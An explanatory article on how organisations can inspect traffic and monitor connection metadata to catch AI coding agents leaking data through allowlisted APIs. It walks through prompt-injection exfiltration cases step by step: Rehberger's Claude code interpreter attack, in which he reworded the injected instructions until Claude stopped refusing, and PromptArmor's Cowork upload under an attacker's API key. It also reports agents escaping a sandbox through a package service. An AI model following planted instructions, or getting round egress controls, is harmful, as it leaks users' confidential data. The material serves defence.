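# Payload inspection and metadata monitoring against data leaks by AI agents through permitted APIs

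## What can be seen of an agent's request to an API

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or calling an API (an interface through which one program asks another for data or work). A coding agent reads a repository, edits files and runs tests. It usually also needs the network to download packages, push code or call services that the code depends on. Many organisations restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment, with a domain allowlist, a list of the only hostnames the agent may contact.

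The restriction is meant to prevent exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it. Agents tend to have access to plenty of sensitive data. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists files of API tokens, the directory that holds a developer's SSH keys, and source code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an optional sandbox for shell commands, and by default a command inside it can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files.

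An allowlist blocks an agent from reaching most destinations but doesn't control what it sends to the permitted ones. An organisation can monitor that traffic by recording metadata about each connection, or by decrypting each request and reading it. How much either method reveals depends on where along the route the organisation observes the traffic.

### One request, from tool call to service

Suppose a company has a coding agent at work on its billing software. The company's allowlist includes `api.example.com`, the address of a service that turns spreadsheets into reports, so this address is a permitted endpoint: an API address that the allowlist lets the agent reach. The agent sends the service a 2 MB file, `customers.csv`, with this request:

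`POST https://api.example.com/v1/files?folder=reports`

POST is the HTTP method for submitting data. One header of the request carries an API key, a secret string that ties the request to an account at the service, and the body carries the file. HTTPS sends the request over TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts the connection and lets the client check the server's certificate. Whether the upload is routine work or a leak depends partly on who owns the account tied to the key, which the hostname doesn't show.

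The request begins as a tool call, which is text the model writes to name an action and its arguments. The tool layer (the software around the model that carries out its actions) checks the call and runs it. Encryption has not started yet, so the tool layer can in principle read everything, but in practice it reads what the model wrote. If the model wrote the upload as one command, the text includes the URL and the file's name, and perhaps the key. If the model runs a script it wrote earlier, the tool layer may see only the script's name. NVIDIA's main argument against relying on application-level controls is that the application can neither observe nor restrain a subprocess once control passes to it. Claude Code's settings show the same limit. Anthropic explains that a rule exempting `docker` commands from the sandbox looks at the text of the call, so it doesn't match a script that runs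 `docker` internally.

A DNS resolver then supplies the IP address for `api.example.com`. The resolver's log can show the requested name, the time and the address of the machine that sent the query, but not whether a connection followed. Where the agent must go through a proxy, the proxy often does the lookup itself, as Claude Code's does, and the log then shows the proxy's address as the source of the query. DNS queries can also be used to send data out, so NVIDIA recommends limiting agents to designated resolvers.

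Next the script opens a connection to port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. A flow recorder, typically a function of a router, firewall or cloud network, logs the two IP addresses, the ports, the start and end times and the number of bytes sent in each direction. In the example, it would log a little over 2 MB going out and a short reply coming back, much as it would for any other file of that size.

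The client has to set up encryption before it sends the request, and its first handshake message normally contains the hostname, unencrypted, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Many websites can share one IP address, so the server needs this name to present the right certificate. A proxy on the route can read the SNI and compare it with the allowlist. If the client is configured to use the proxy, it sends the name even earlier, when it asks the proxy to CONNECT to `api.example.com:443`. A conventional proxy then opens a pipe to the server and forwards bytes both ways without seeing their contents, according to mitmproxy, an open-source tool for intercepting web traffic. Claude Code's built-in proxy works like this by default.

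A proxy that terminates TLS answers the client in the service's place, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. According to Cloudflare's *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, an interceptor in that position can read, change or block anything the client sends or receives. A later section covers how the client comes to accept the proxy, and the drawbacks of this approach.

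The service receives the request last and decrypts it to act on it. The service also has a record of which account the API key belongs to and who can log in to that account, which no observer on the network has by default.

| Observer | What it can read of the example | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Tool layer, before encryption | The text of the tool call: the URL, file name and perhaps the key for a direct upload command; often only a script's name otherwise | What a subprocess does once it is running |
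| DNS resolver | A query for `api.example.com`, its time, and the address that asked | Path, key and file; whether a connection followed |
| Flow recorder | Both IP addresses, port 443, start and end times, a little over 2 MB sent | The hostname, unless someone matches the entry with DNS logs; the request itself |
| Proxy that handles only the hostname | `api.example.com` and port 443, plus addresses, times and sizes | Method, path, query string, headers and file |
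| Proxy that terminates TLS | The whole request, with the key and the contents of `customers.csv` | Whose account the key opens, unless the organisation supplies a list; anything the sender encrypted beforehand |
| The service | The whole request, and the account behind the key | Anything the sender encrypted beforehand with a key the service lacks |

### Where payload ends and metadata begins

Payload here means everything encrypted in an HTTPS request: the path, query string, headers and body. Connection metadata means what an observer can record without decrypting the request: addresses, the hostname if it is visible, and the size, timing and number of connections.

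A URL is part metadata and part payload, though people tend to think of it all as metadata because it is an address. The split comes at the first slash after the hostname. Under the HTTP standard, RFC 9110, the path and query string identify a resource within the server's own namespace, and a client must secure any request for an `https` address before sending it. So `/v1/files?folder=reports` is payload. The method is also payload, since it travels inside the same encrypted message. Without decryption, an observer can only guess from the byte counts whether the agent fetched a file or uploaded one.

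Ordinary TLS encryption hides the contents of a file an agent sends but exposes its approximate length, so the contents count as payload and the length as metadata. The server's certificate was metadata in older versions of TLS, which left it readable, but it counts as payload in version 1.3, which encrypts it.

The hostname appears twice, once in the handshake and again inside the encrypted request. A filter that reads only the handshake cannot check whether the two match. Anthropic warns that its proxy decides based on a hostname the client supplies, so code in the sandbox could reach hosts outside the allowlist through domain fronting, which shows an allowed name in the handshake and puts a different one in the encrypted request. The names can also differ for legitimate reasons. Under the HTTP standard, a client using HTTP/2 or HTTP/3 may reuse a connection for a second hostname if the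 server's certificate covers both names and the client believes it could have connected to that host directly. One connection may carry many requests, so the name in the handshake may not match the hostname in every request.

Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, specify an extension, ECH, that encrypts the visible copy of the hostname. They call this plaintext SNI perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted. A large hosting provider publishes a public key, usually through DNS. The client uses that key to encrypt its real opening message, including the real hostname, and wraps the result in an outer message that carries only a public name for the provider. If the service in the example used ECH, an observer on the route would see the provider's name instead of `api.example.com` and could not tell which of the provider's customers the agent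 was contacting.

ECH takes useful information away from a filter that depends on SNI, but Rescorla and colleagues note that the provider stays identifiable and that the IP address or an unencrypted DNS query may still reveal the hostname. An organisation that manages its own machines can disable ECH by policy or decrypt the traffic instead. ECH also doesn't affect the CONNECT request, which the client sends to the proxy before the TLS handshake begins. Clients with no usable key may send a dummy version of the extension, so its presence in a log doesn't prove that a name was hidden.

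For now, SNI seems to be usually visible, with the exceptions concentrated at one provider. Ullrich (2026), in *Encrypted Client Hello*, reported that the ECH standard was published in early March 2026, together with a companion standard for delivering the keys through DNS. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned more than 13 million domains and found 1.1 million active deployments, 99.99% of them controlled by Cloudflare. They also found that roughly one in five Firefox clients starts an ECH handshake on a given day. These figures cover websites and a browser, so they are weak evidence about the command-line tools and programming libraries through which agents mostly make requests. In the slides for the study, HPI's *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), the team adds that the privacy gain depends on encrypted DNS, because otherwise the lookup exposes the name.

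### Explicit proxies, transparent proxies and TLS termination

A transparent proxy redirects traffic through itself but does not necessarily decrypt it. Discussions of agent security often use the term to mean a proxy that reads encrypted traffic. This mistake matters when a team buys a proxy to inspect content and the proxy only redirects traffic.

Explicit and transparent proxies differ only in how traffic reaches them. An explicit proxy is one that the client has settings for. The HTTP standard calls this simply a "proxy" and defines it as an intermediary that the client chooses, usually through local configuration. With a transparent proxy, also known as an interception proxy, a router or firewall redirects the connection to the proxy, so the client neither chooses it nor needs any configuration.

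Either kind of proxy can operate with or without terminating TLS. The mitmproxy documentation describes both kinds for HTTPS, and the steps are nearly identical once the client starts its TLS handshake. "Transparent" means only that the client needs no configuration. A transparent proxy that does not terminate TLS can read only the SNI and the sizes, like any other observer on the route.

A proxy can decrypt traffic without inspecting it. Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its proxy terminate TLS so that it can replace a placeholder with a real credential in outgoing requests. Anthropic states that this setting adds no content filtering and directs users who want inspection to run their own proxy. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a git proxy for the web version of Claude Code that does check what passes through it, for instance whether the agent is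 pushing only to the configured branch, before it attaches the real GitHub token.

An explicit proxy, unlike a transparent one, relies on the client's cooperation, because a program can ignore its proxy settings. It is therefore a boundary only if the network offers no other way out. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux runs commands in a separate network namespace with no connection of its own, so a program that ignores the proxy settings, as most database drivers do, cannot connect even to a permitted host.

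### Why the cause of a leak should not matter to the control

`customers.csv` could leak by several routes. The one that gets the most attention is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. NVIDIA treats it as the primary threat to coding agents and lists its sources as malicious repositories and pull requests, git histories, the instruction files that agents load at startup, and responses from MCP servers (add-on programs that supply an agent with tools and data). Another route is a compromised dependency, a software package that someone has tampered with. The agent installs it for a legitimate purpose, but the package's code runs with the agent's access and can send the file without any instruction from the model. The agent may also make a mistake, such as attaching the customer file instead of the test file,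 or uploading real data to a service because that looked like the quickest way to finish the task.

Defences aimed at the model address only some of these cases. Training a model to disregard planted instructions doesn't stop a package from opening its own connection, and a scan for tampered packages won't catch an honest mistake. But every case has to produce a request to a host the agent can reach. Anthropic says its sandbox boundary holds "regardless of what the model chose to run", because the operating system enforces it on the running process. Similarly, a proxy outside the sandbox can act on a request regardless of what caused it.

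The causes of a leak differ in how hard the sender tries to avoid notice. An agent that attaches the wrong file will send it as it is, whereas an attacker who writes the instructions or the package can disguise the data. A control that catches every accident may still miss the attacker, so a test that uses only accidents will overstate how well the control works.

The other is coverage, since a proxy can check only the traffic that passes through it. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules and is not restricted by the sandbox's list of allowed domains, while local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the agent in the example had uploaded `customers.csv` through an MCP server, the sandbox's proxy would not have recorded the upload. Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process inside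 a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox runtime, so that one boundary covers shell commands, built-in tools and MCP servers.

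## Why a trusted domain does not make a request safe

Even if the container closes those gaps, so that all the agent's requests pass through the proxy, `customers.csv` can still leak through `api.example.com` because the company has approved that domain.

The belief that an approved destination is safe rests on an argument that people seldom write out:

1. The company trusts the operator of every domain on the list.
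2. Whatever the agent sends to such a domain stays with the operator and the user for whom the agent is working.
3. Therefore no outsider receives it.

A company can check the first premise by finding out who runs the service, reading the contract and deciding whether it would give that operator its customer records. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (PromptArmor, 2026) advises against approving an individual's personal website if the agent handles sensitive data, unless that person has a long record of being reputable.

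The second premise is about how the service works, whatever the operator's reputation. An honest, competent storage company will still deliver a file to whichever account the sender's key gives access to. The premise can hold when one organisation has a hostname to itself, as with a company's own git server, but it fails when many customers share a hostname. Customers share hostnames on most of the public services a coding agent uses: package registries, code hosting, cloud storage and AI companies' APIs.

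Anthropic admits in *How we contain Claude across products* that it had mistakenly thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. After a leak through its own API, it began to see each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain lets the agent use every function available there.

### Four ways out through a permitted endpoint

The simplest way for an outsider to receive data is to open an account on the same service. The spreadsheet service at `api.example.com` sells accounts to anyone, so an attacker can buy one and put its API key in the instructions planted for the agent. The agent then sends the same POST request as it would for a legitimate upload, with the same path and file but a different key. The file arrives in the attacker's account even though the service has worked as intended.

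Companies that keep their documents in Google Workspace often allow `docs.google.com`, but Google Forms uses the same hostname, and anyone can create a form. PromptArmor points out that a link can carry a prefilled submission, so an agent can send data to a form's owner just by requesting a URL with GET, the ordinary method for fetching a page.

A developer who wants the agent to reach one Amazon storage bucket may allow the wildcard `*.amazonaws.com`, which also matches buckets created by any other Amazon customer. Listing the exact hostname blocks those other buckets, but it doesn't help with `docs.google.com`, where the company's documents and the attacker's form share a hostname.

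Agents fetch code from GitHub and packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, but both sites also let users publish. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can put data in a public repository or package, which the attacker can then download without an account. The agent may well publish with the developer's own login, so a check on the account would find nothing wrong. An agent could also leak data without an attacker, by creating a public repository when the developer wanted a private one.

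Some services forward data or fetch addresses on request. For instance, an office chat service may use its own servers to fetch any page linked in a message and build a preview. If the agent posts a link to an attacker's site with data in the address, the chat service requests that address, and the attacker can read the data in the site's logs. Only the connection to the chat service passes through the company's proxy.

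Redirects can also carry data from a trusted domain to another site. OpenAI warns in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that checking only the first domain misses them. Tenable, a security company, found such a gap in ChatGPT, which always accepted links to bing.com as safe. Bing's search results use bing.com addresses that redirect to the listed sites, so the researchers, who had their own sites in Bing's index, had bing.com links that led to them. A network proxy with an allowlist can catch this kind of redirect, because the agent has to open a new connection to the second site. The proxy can't catch the link preview, because the chat service opens that connection from its own network.

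An outsider may also learn something from a side effect of a request without receiving the request. Package registries such as npm publish download counts. If an attacker owns an obscure package, a download by the agent can show up in its count, so the planted instructions can have the agent answer a yes-or-no question by downloading the package or not. Other people's downloads make the count less reliable, and each answer carries only one bit. Leaking `customers.csv` this way would take about 16 million answers, but a 128-bit secret key would take only 128.

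These routes give a company four questions to ask about any endpoint before approving it:

| Question | What a "yes" allows | Whose account the agent might use |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider open an account here? | An upload straight into the outsider's account | The outsider's |
| Can the public read anything that users put here? | Publication of the data where anyone can collect it | The company's own |
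| Does the service forward requests, or fetch addresses that a user supplies? | Delivery to a host that isn't on the allowlist | The company's own |
| Can an outsider see anything change when a request arrives? | A slow leak, a few bits at a time | Any account, or none |

The answers have to cover everything behind the hostname, including products the company never meant to use. The last column helps in choosing a remedy. Account binding, which limits requests to accounts the company has approved, would stop an upload under an attacker's key but not a public post from a developer's own account.

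### Rehberger's demonstration against the code interpreter

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could use Anthropic's own API to take data from users of its chat service, claude.ai. He described the attack in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Anthropic had recently given network access to Claude's code interpreter, a sandbox in which the model writes and runs programs. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed access to a short, documented list of domains, the first of which was `api.anthropic.com`.

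One part of that API, the Files API, lets customers upload files to the Anthropic account that their API key opens. The attack used this in four steps:

1. The user gives Claude a document that came from the attacker and asks for a summary.
2. Claude follows instructions in the document, looks up the user's most recent conversation with a feature for searching past chats, and saves it as a file in the sandbox.
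3. Claude runs code that uploads the file through the Files API, using the attacker's key.
4. The attacker opens the file in their own Anthropic account.

Rehberger cites the documentation's limit of 30 MB per file and notes that an attacker can upload several files. In his own demonstration he uploaded much less, a text file containing one conversation. The 2 MB `customers.csv` would fit easily within the limit.

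Rehberger's first attempt worked, but Claude refused later versions of the instructions, and he found that it was especially likely to refuse when an API key was visible. He eventually wrote a version that Claude accepted. Claude's refusals therefore depended on how he presented the request, but the allowlist would have permitted the upload in every version.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed and blamed the default network configuration. "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," he wrote. On 30 October he added a correction from Anthropic, which had confirmed that such leaks are in scope and that it should not have closed the report. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs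 Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* says Anthropic reversed its decision after Rehberger had published the attack.

A company that classifies the flaw as a model safety issue will train the model to refuse, while one that classifies it as a faulty boundary will change what the sandbox lets through. Rehberger proposed changing the sandbox so that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

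Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. A later version of the help page, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, repeats this advice. It lists network access as on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for new Enterprise customers. For Team plans, it lists the default as on in one place and off in another, so Team account owners should check the setting.

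### The same route out of Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork worked on a folder the user selected on their own computer and ran code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. An allowlist restricted the VM's network traffic, and `api.anthropic.com` was again on the list.

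Two days after the release, PromptArmor published a demonstration titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In it, a user connects a folder of confidential real-estate files, uploads a Word document that appears to be a "skill" (a file of instructions that teaches Claude a particular task), and asks Cowork to analyse the folder. Hidden text in the document leads Claude to upload the largest file it can find to the attacker's Anthropic account, using a key that the text supplies. Cowork never asks the user for approval. The uploaded file is a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, and the attacker can then ask Claude questions about it.

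PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for its main demonstration. In a separate test, it used a malicious integration guide to get the larger Opus 4.5, which it describes as harder to manipulate, to leak customer records through the same upload. It reported no success rates for either model, so the tests show that data could be leaked this way, but not how often an attack would work. Neither the tests nor Rehberger's demonstration shows that anyone had used this method against real users.

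According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger reported but not fixed it, and Cowork inherited it. Cowork ran on the desktop and had access to whole folders of a user's files, so an attacker could take more than the chat history Rehberger had targeted.

Anthropic had told Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. His objection seems right for this attack, because the upload was a single command to an Anthropic address, and a user would have had to notice that the key in it belonged to someone else.

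### What Anthropic changed, and what it says now

Anthropic described its fix in May 2026 and acknowledged that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It attributes the discovery of the flaw to an unnamed third party, and Willison (2026) links the flaw to the Files API route he had covered earlier.

The fix is a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. Each VM receives a token valid only for its own session, and the proxy rejects any request without that token, including one that uses a key planted by an attacker. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, which closes one of the forwarding routes. Both checks examine the contents of the request, while the original check examined only the hostname.

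Anthropic put the proxy in the VM because a request's origin can be identified only there. Its servers can look up which account a key opens, but they cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other API client. An upload under the attacker's key would therefore look like an ordinary customer storing a file.

Anthropic describes this proxy as part of Cowork but doesn't say whether the code interpreter in claude.ai, where Rehberger found the route, got an equivalent.

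According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Cowork sessions have since moved to temporary environments on Anthropic's servers, and the change reached new desktop tasks on Pro and Max plans on 6 October. These environments can't connect to the user's home or company network, and they reach local files through the desktop app, only in folders the user has connected. Anthropic doesn't mention the session-token check on that page, so customers can't tell from it whether the check still applies in the cloud.

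Anthropic says on the page that the chance of an attack is "still non-zero" and tells users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents. As with Claude Code's sandbox, Cowork's network egress settings don't cover web fetch or MCP connections, which in Cowork include the Chrome extension. They also don't cover web search. Web fetch, however, can open only search results and addresses the user has shared.

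Anthropic also advises users to extend internet access only to sites they trust. This repeats the first premise of the argument for allowlists, and it would not have prevented either demonstration, because the upload involved only Anthropic's own site.

For the code interpreter, Anthropic recommends starting with network access off, then allowing package managers, and then adding specific domains as the organisation needs them. It says that turning the network off eliminates the risk of a leak to external servers, but notes further down the page that MCP integrations can still communicate whatever the network setting.

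### What allowlists still do well

Defenders of allowlists can accept all of this and still argue that the list provides most of the protection. It restricts an attacker, who could otherwise have the agent send data to any server on the internet, to hosts the company has already approved. The attacker then has to find a usable function on one of those hosts, and there are few enough of them for someone to examine. PromptArmor, which documented the Cowork leak, still calls the allowlist the primary defence against an agent that someone has tricked into sending data out over HTTP.

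In February 2026, a researcher on an internal red team at Anthropic, which attacks its own organisation to test its defences, persuaded an employee to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step had Claude read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. Defences in the model had little basis for detecting the attack because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment would have stopped the theft, such as egress rules that block requests to the outside address.

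This defence holds for the destinations an allowlist blocks but is weaker for those it permits, because a short list helps only if someone examines what each host can do. The code interpreter's default list was short and public, yet the leak went through a host owned by Anthropic, which wrote the list. Rehberger suspected that other domains on the list would allow similar attacks. The number of entries is also a poor measure of exposure, since a single entry for GitHub allows access to every public repository there.

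OpenAI argues that strict domain lists also produce frequent warnings when agents browse the web, which trains people to click through without thinking. It checks exact URLs instead. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records URLs it finds on the public web. The agent may open those automatically, because a URL that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. For any other URL, the agent looks for a different site or warns the user first.

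OpenAI limits its claim to data in the URL. The check suits an agent that reads articles, but it doesn't cover the request body, where an agent sends `customers.csv`. The check also requires the full URL, which a proxy can read only if it terminates TLS. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger says the problem is not solved but attacks have become more complex.

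### When a short list is enough

An allowlist can be enough on its own if the answer to all four questions is no for every entry and the company trusts each operator with everything the agent can read. That trust is necessary because the agent might send the wrong file to the right service. A company's own git server could meet these conditions, as could a storage host listed by its exact name, if only the company's staff can read what it holds. Few leaks can then get past a proxy that checks hostnames, provided that the hostname it checks is the real one.

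Some commercial services come close. Anthropic offers US government agencies a version of Claude that runs on its own hostname, outside claude.ai and anthropic.com. Personal accounts can't sign in there, and Anthropic issues no API keys for model requests on it, so an attacker would have no equivalent of the key used in both demonstrations. However, the service does forward web searches to a search provider.

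An internal package mirror, a server that keeps copies of public packages for a company's machines, can also look like a safe allowlist entry. Only one company uses it, but it usually needs an outside connection to get new packages. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had exploited a vulnerability in the internal package service they were permitted to use, and had reached the public internet through it the previous month. A mirror therefore needs its own egress rules limiting it to the registries it copies from.

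Many coding agents need access to hosts that serve more than one customer. Anthropic could not take `api.anthropic.com` off Cowork's list of allowed domains, because the product doesn't function without it, and a developer whose code is on GitHub has the same difficulty with `github.com`. Whether a request to a shared host is a leak can depend on the API key it carries or the repository it names, and HTTPS encrypts both.

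## What connection metadata can and cannot detect

Without decryption, a monitor has to judge the upload of `customers.csv` by its connection metadata. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents keep a very simple log of such metadata. According to Docker's *Network policies*, the log has one entry for each host a sandbox has contacted, with the hostname and port, the rule that allowed or blocked the traffic, the time of the latest request and a running count. It doesn't include sizes, so a 2 MB upload and a 2 KB query look the same. A flow recorder provides the byte counts and start and end times that most detection methods need.

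### How the main methods work

The simplest method is to check destinations. The monitor collects hostnames from DNS queries, CONNECT requests and TLS handshakes, and compares them with the hosts the agent has contacted before. If the company has an allowlist, the proxy refuses unknown hosts, but the refusals are still worth reading. If an agent that maintains billing software tries five file-sharing sites, something has probably gone wrong, even though every attempt failed. The upload to `api.example.com` wouldn't raise an alarm, because the agent contacts that host every day.

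A log on the agent's own computer can also show which program made a DNS lookup. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding AI agents that employees run without permission, suggests a rule that flags any process that looks up an AI model's hostname and then starts a shell. The rule can use records from Sysmon, Microsoft's monitoring tool for Windows. The rule doesn't work for agents inside containers or virtual machines, because the computer's log doesn't cover them.

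To monitor upload volume, the company adds up the bytes an agent sends to each host, per connection and per hour, and sets a threshold for an alarm. The ratio of upload to download can catch smaller transfers. A package download might send 5 KB and receive 5 MB, a ratio of 0.001, while uploading `customers.csv` sends 2 MB and receives perhaps 2 KB, a ratio of 1,000. A ratio that high would be alarming for a package registry that only supplies downloads, but it is much weaker evidence of a leak for a git server or an AI model's API, where agents upload all day.

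Timing can expose software that contacts an external host on a schedule. The monitor takes the gaps between successive connections to a host and divides their standard deviation by their mean. A result close to zero means the gaps are nearly equal, as when a program connects every 60 seconds. Plenty of harmless software also connects at regular intervals, for instance to check for updates, and an attacker can make the gaps irregular. The time of day can help detect leaks by human employees but is of little use for agents that work through the night.

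TLS client fingerprints help identify the software that opened a connection. In its first handshake message, a client lists the TLS versions, encryption methods and extensions it supports, and these lists often differ between programs. JA3 turns the list into a short code. JA4, a newer method, sorts the entries first, so a client that shuffles them keeps the same code. If the agent always contacts `api.example.com` through one Python library, a connection with a different fingerprint might come from a tampered package with its own networking code. But if planted instructions have the agent upload the file with its usual library, the fingerprint won't change.

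All these measurements are more useful with a baseline for each pair of agent and destination. Over a few weeks, the monitor records the usual number of connections, bytes in each direction, gaps and fingerprints for each pair, for example the billing agent and `api.example.com`. It then scores each new connection by how much it differs from that record. The monitor needs separate baselines because a 2 MB upload is ordinary for a git server but very unusual for a package registry.

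### Large uploads and small secrets

Suppose the billing agent's requests to `api.example.com` are normally about 100 KB. A 30 MB upload would be 300 times that size, and `customers.csv` would be 20 times. If the company set its alarm at ten times the usual size, both would trigger it.

Now suppose the agent leaks a 3,000-byte key, about the size of a file that holds a large SSH key, and spreads it evenly over 300 ordinary requests:

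- 3,000 bytes ÷ 300 requests = 10 bytes per request
- 10 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Each request grows by only 0.01%. The 300 requests total 30 MB, the same as the large upload, but the agent would have sent nearly all of that data anyway.

Averaging many requests doesn't help much. If normal request sizes have a standard deviation of 1,000 bytes, or 1% of the average size, the average of 300 requests has a standard error of 1,000 ÷ √300, or about 58 bytes, which hides a shift of 10 bytes. Even with the exact true average as a baseline, a monitor would need 40,000 requests before the shift reached two standard errors. Real agents' requests probably vary by far more than 1%.

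Volume monitoring therefore protects a customer database much better than it protects a key. A company can also limit the size of a leak by capping how much an agent may send, but any cap high enough for normal work still allows 3,000 bytes through.

### Why most alarms are false

Leaks are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Consider a company whose agents make 100,000 connections a day, of which 5 are leaks. Its detector catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary connections. On an average day, the results are:

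| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Ordinary connections | 100 | 99,895 | 99,995 |

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is roughly 4% (4.5 of about 104.5 a day). Recall, the share of leaks caught, is 90%. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes almost nine hours a day.

Catching every leak would raise precision only to about 5%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 31%, so the false alarm rate matters more when a company compares products. Half of the alarms would be real if the detector wrongly flagged only about one in 22,000 ordinary connections.

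The company can reduce the workload by grouping alarms from the same agent session, or by investigating only when several signals point to a leak. The second method will usually miss some leaks that a single signal would have caught, probably those that leave only faint traces in the metadata.

### Why agents are hard to baseline

The detector in that example needs a clear baseline of ordinary traffic, which is difficult to establish for agents. At each step, a coding agent typically sends the model's API a long context containing the task, earlier steps and parts of the files it has read. Ordinary traffic therefore includes large uploads of confidential source code to an outside company many times an hour.

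Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded agents' network traffic alongside logs of what the agents were doing. In one run of Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, traffic came in bursts near the start of each new step. Claude Code passed web searches to the model's servers, so the searches appeared on the network mostly as traffic to those servers. Across two groups of research tasks, the model's servers accounted for 57% and 59% of the traffic. Much of an agent's varied work therefore shows up in monitoring as bursts to a single host.

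An agent's work also changes with its instructions. The billing agent may rename variables on Monday and upload test data on Tuesday, and an update that gives its model a longer context can change the size of every request. If the company sets thresholds loose enough to allow for these changes, a leak can go undetected.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that people routinely send text to outside AI services for summaries and code, so ordinary use and deliberate exfiltration share the same interface and network path. The paper cites figures from Cyberhaven, a data security company, which classified 34.8% of the data that workers submitted to AI tools as sensitive. On these figures, sending sensitive data to an AI service is too common to be a useful warning sign by itself.

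Metadata monitoring suits an agent with a narrow job much better than a general coding agent. If an agent produces the same report every night from the same three services, the baseline for its normal connections can be tight, and a new pattern deserves attention.

### What the detection studies found

Li and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of whether traffic patterns reveal an agent's misuse. Their dataset contains 3,114 agent runs across 20 tasks, with 276,417 network flows. In 416 harmful runs, all in an isolated environment, the agent attacked a web application, wrote malicious code or tried to evade a sandbox. The team masked identifying fields such as IP addresses, then trained 13 existing traffic analysis methods on packet headers, sizes, directions and timing.

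The test set had 189 harmless and 20 malicious runs, so a program that labelled every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate. All 13 methods scored above 90%, but seven of them caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, originally developed to recognise websites, was one of the better methods. It caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones.

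Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the web attacks, which involve distinctive scanning and probing, but none of the malicious code writing or sandbox evasion. Li and colleagues explain that the traffic for those tasks closely resembles normal coding. An upload to a permitted endpoint probably looks more like the coding cases than the web attacks, though the dataset has no separate exfiltration task that would test this.

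Even the good results may not carry over to a company's network. The team split the runs at random within each task, so the training and test sets contained different runs of the same tasks. A real attacker's task would be new to the detector. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, emphasise splitting data realistically and keeping test information out of training. The test set is also too small to measure the false alarm rates that matter. Several methods flagged none of the 189 harmless runs, but a method with a true false alarm rate of 1% would also flag none about 15% of the time.

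*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tested detection of exfiltration itself. I2P relays traffic through other users' computers to hide who is communicating. The researchers first separated I2P traffic from other traffic, then classified it as exfiltration or legitimate use. Byte counts were the most useful features in the second stage, which caught 92.85% of exfiltration and was 91.11% accurate overall. Accuracy is a weighted average of the success rates on the two kinds of traffic, so the rate on legitimate traffic must be below 91.11%, which means more than 8.8% of it was wrongly flagged.

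The researchers consider their false alarm rate manageable, and it may be manageable for the small amount of I2P traffic on a typical company network. The same rate applied to 100,000 agent connections a day would produce more than 8,800 false alarms. An allowlist would also normally block I2P, so the study is weak evidence about leaks through approved services.

### How much encrypted model traffic reveals

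Sizes and timing can reveal a surprising amount under favourable conditions. *Whisper Leak*, a study by Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tested whether an observer could identify the topic of a user's question from the encrypted traffic of AI chat services.

The attack exploits how chat services stream their answers. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the service sends them one at a time or in small groups as they appear. Encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so an observer can work out the length of the text inside. The sequence of lengths and the time between messages form a pattern that varies with the topic.

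McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained three types of classifier to pick out the money laundering questions and tested them on versions that were not in the training data. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. The best classifier's lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

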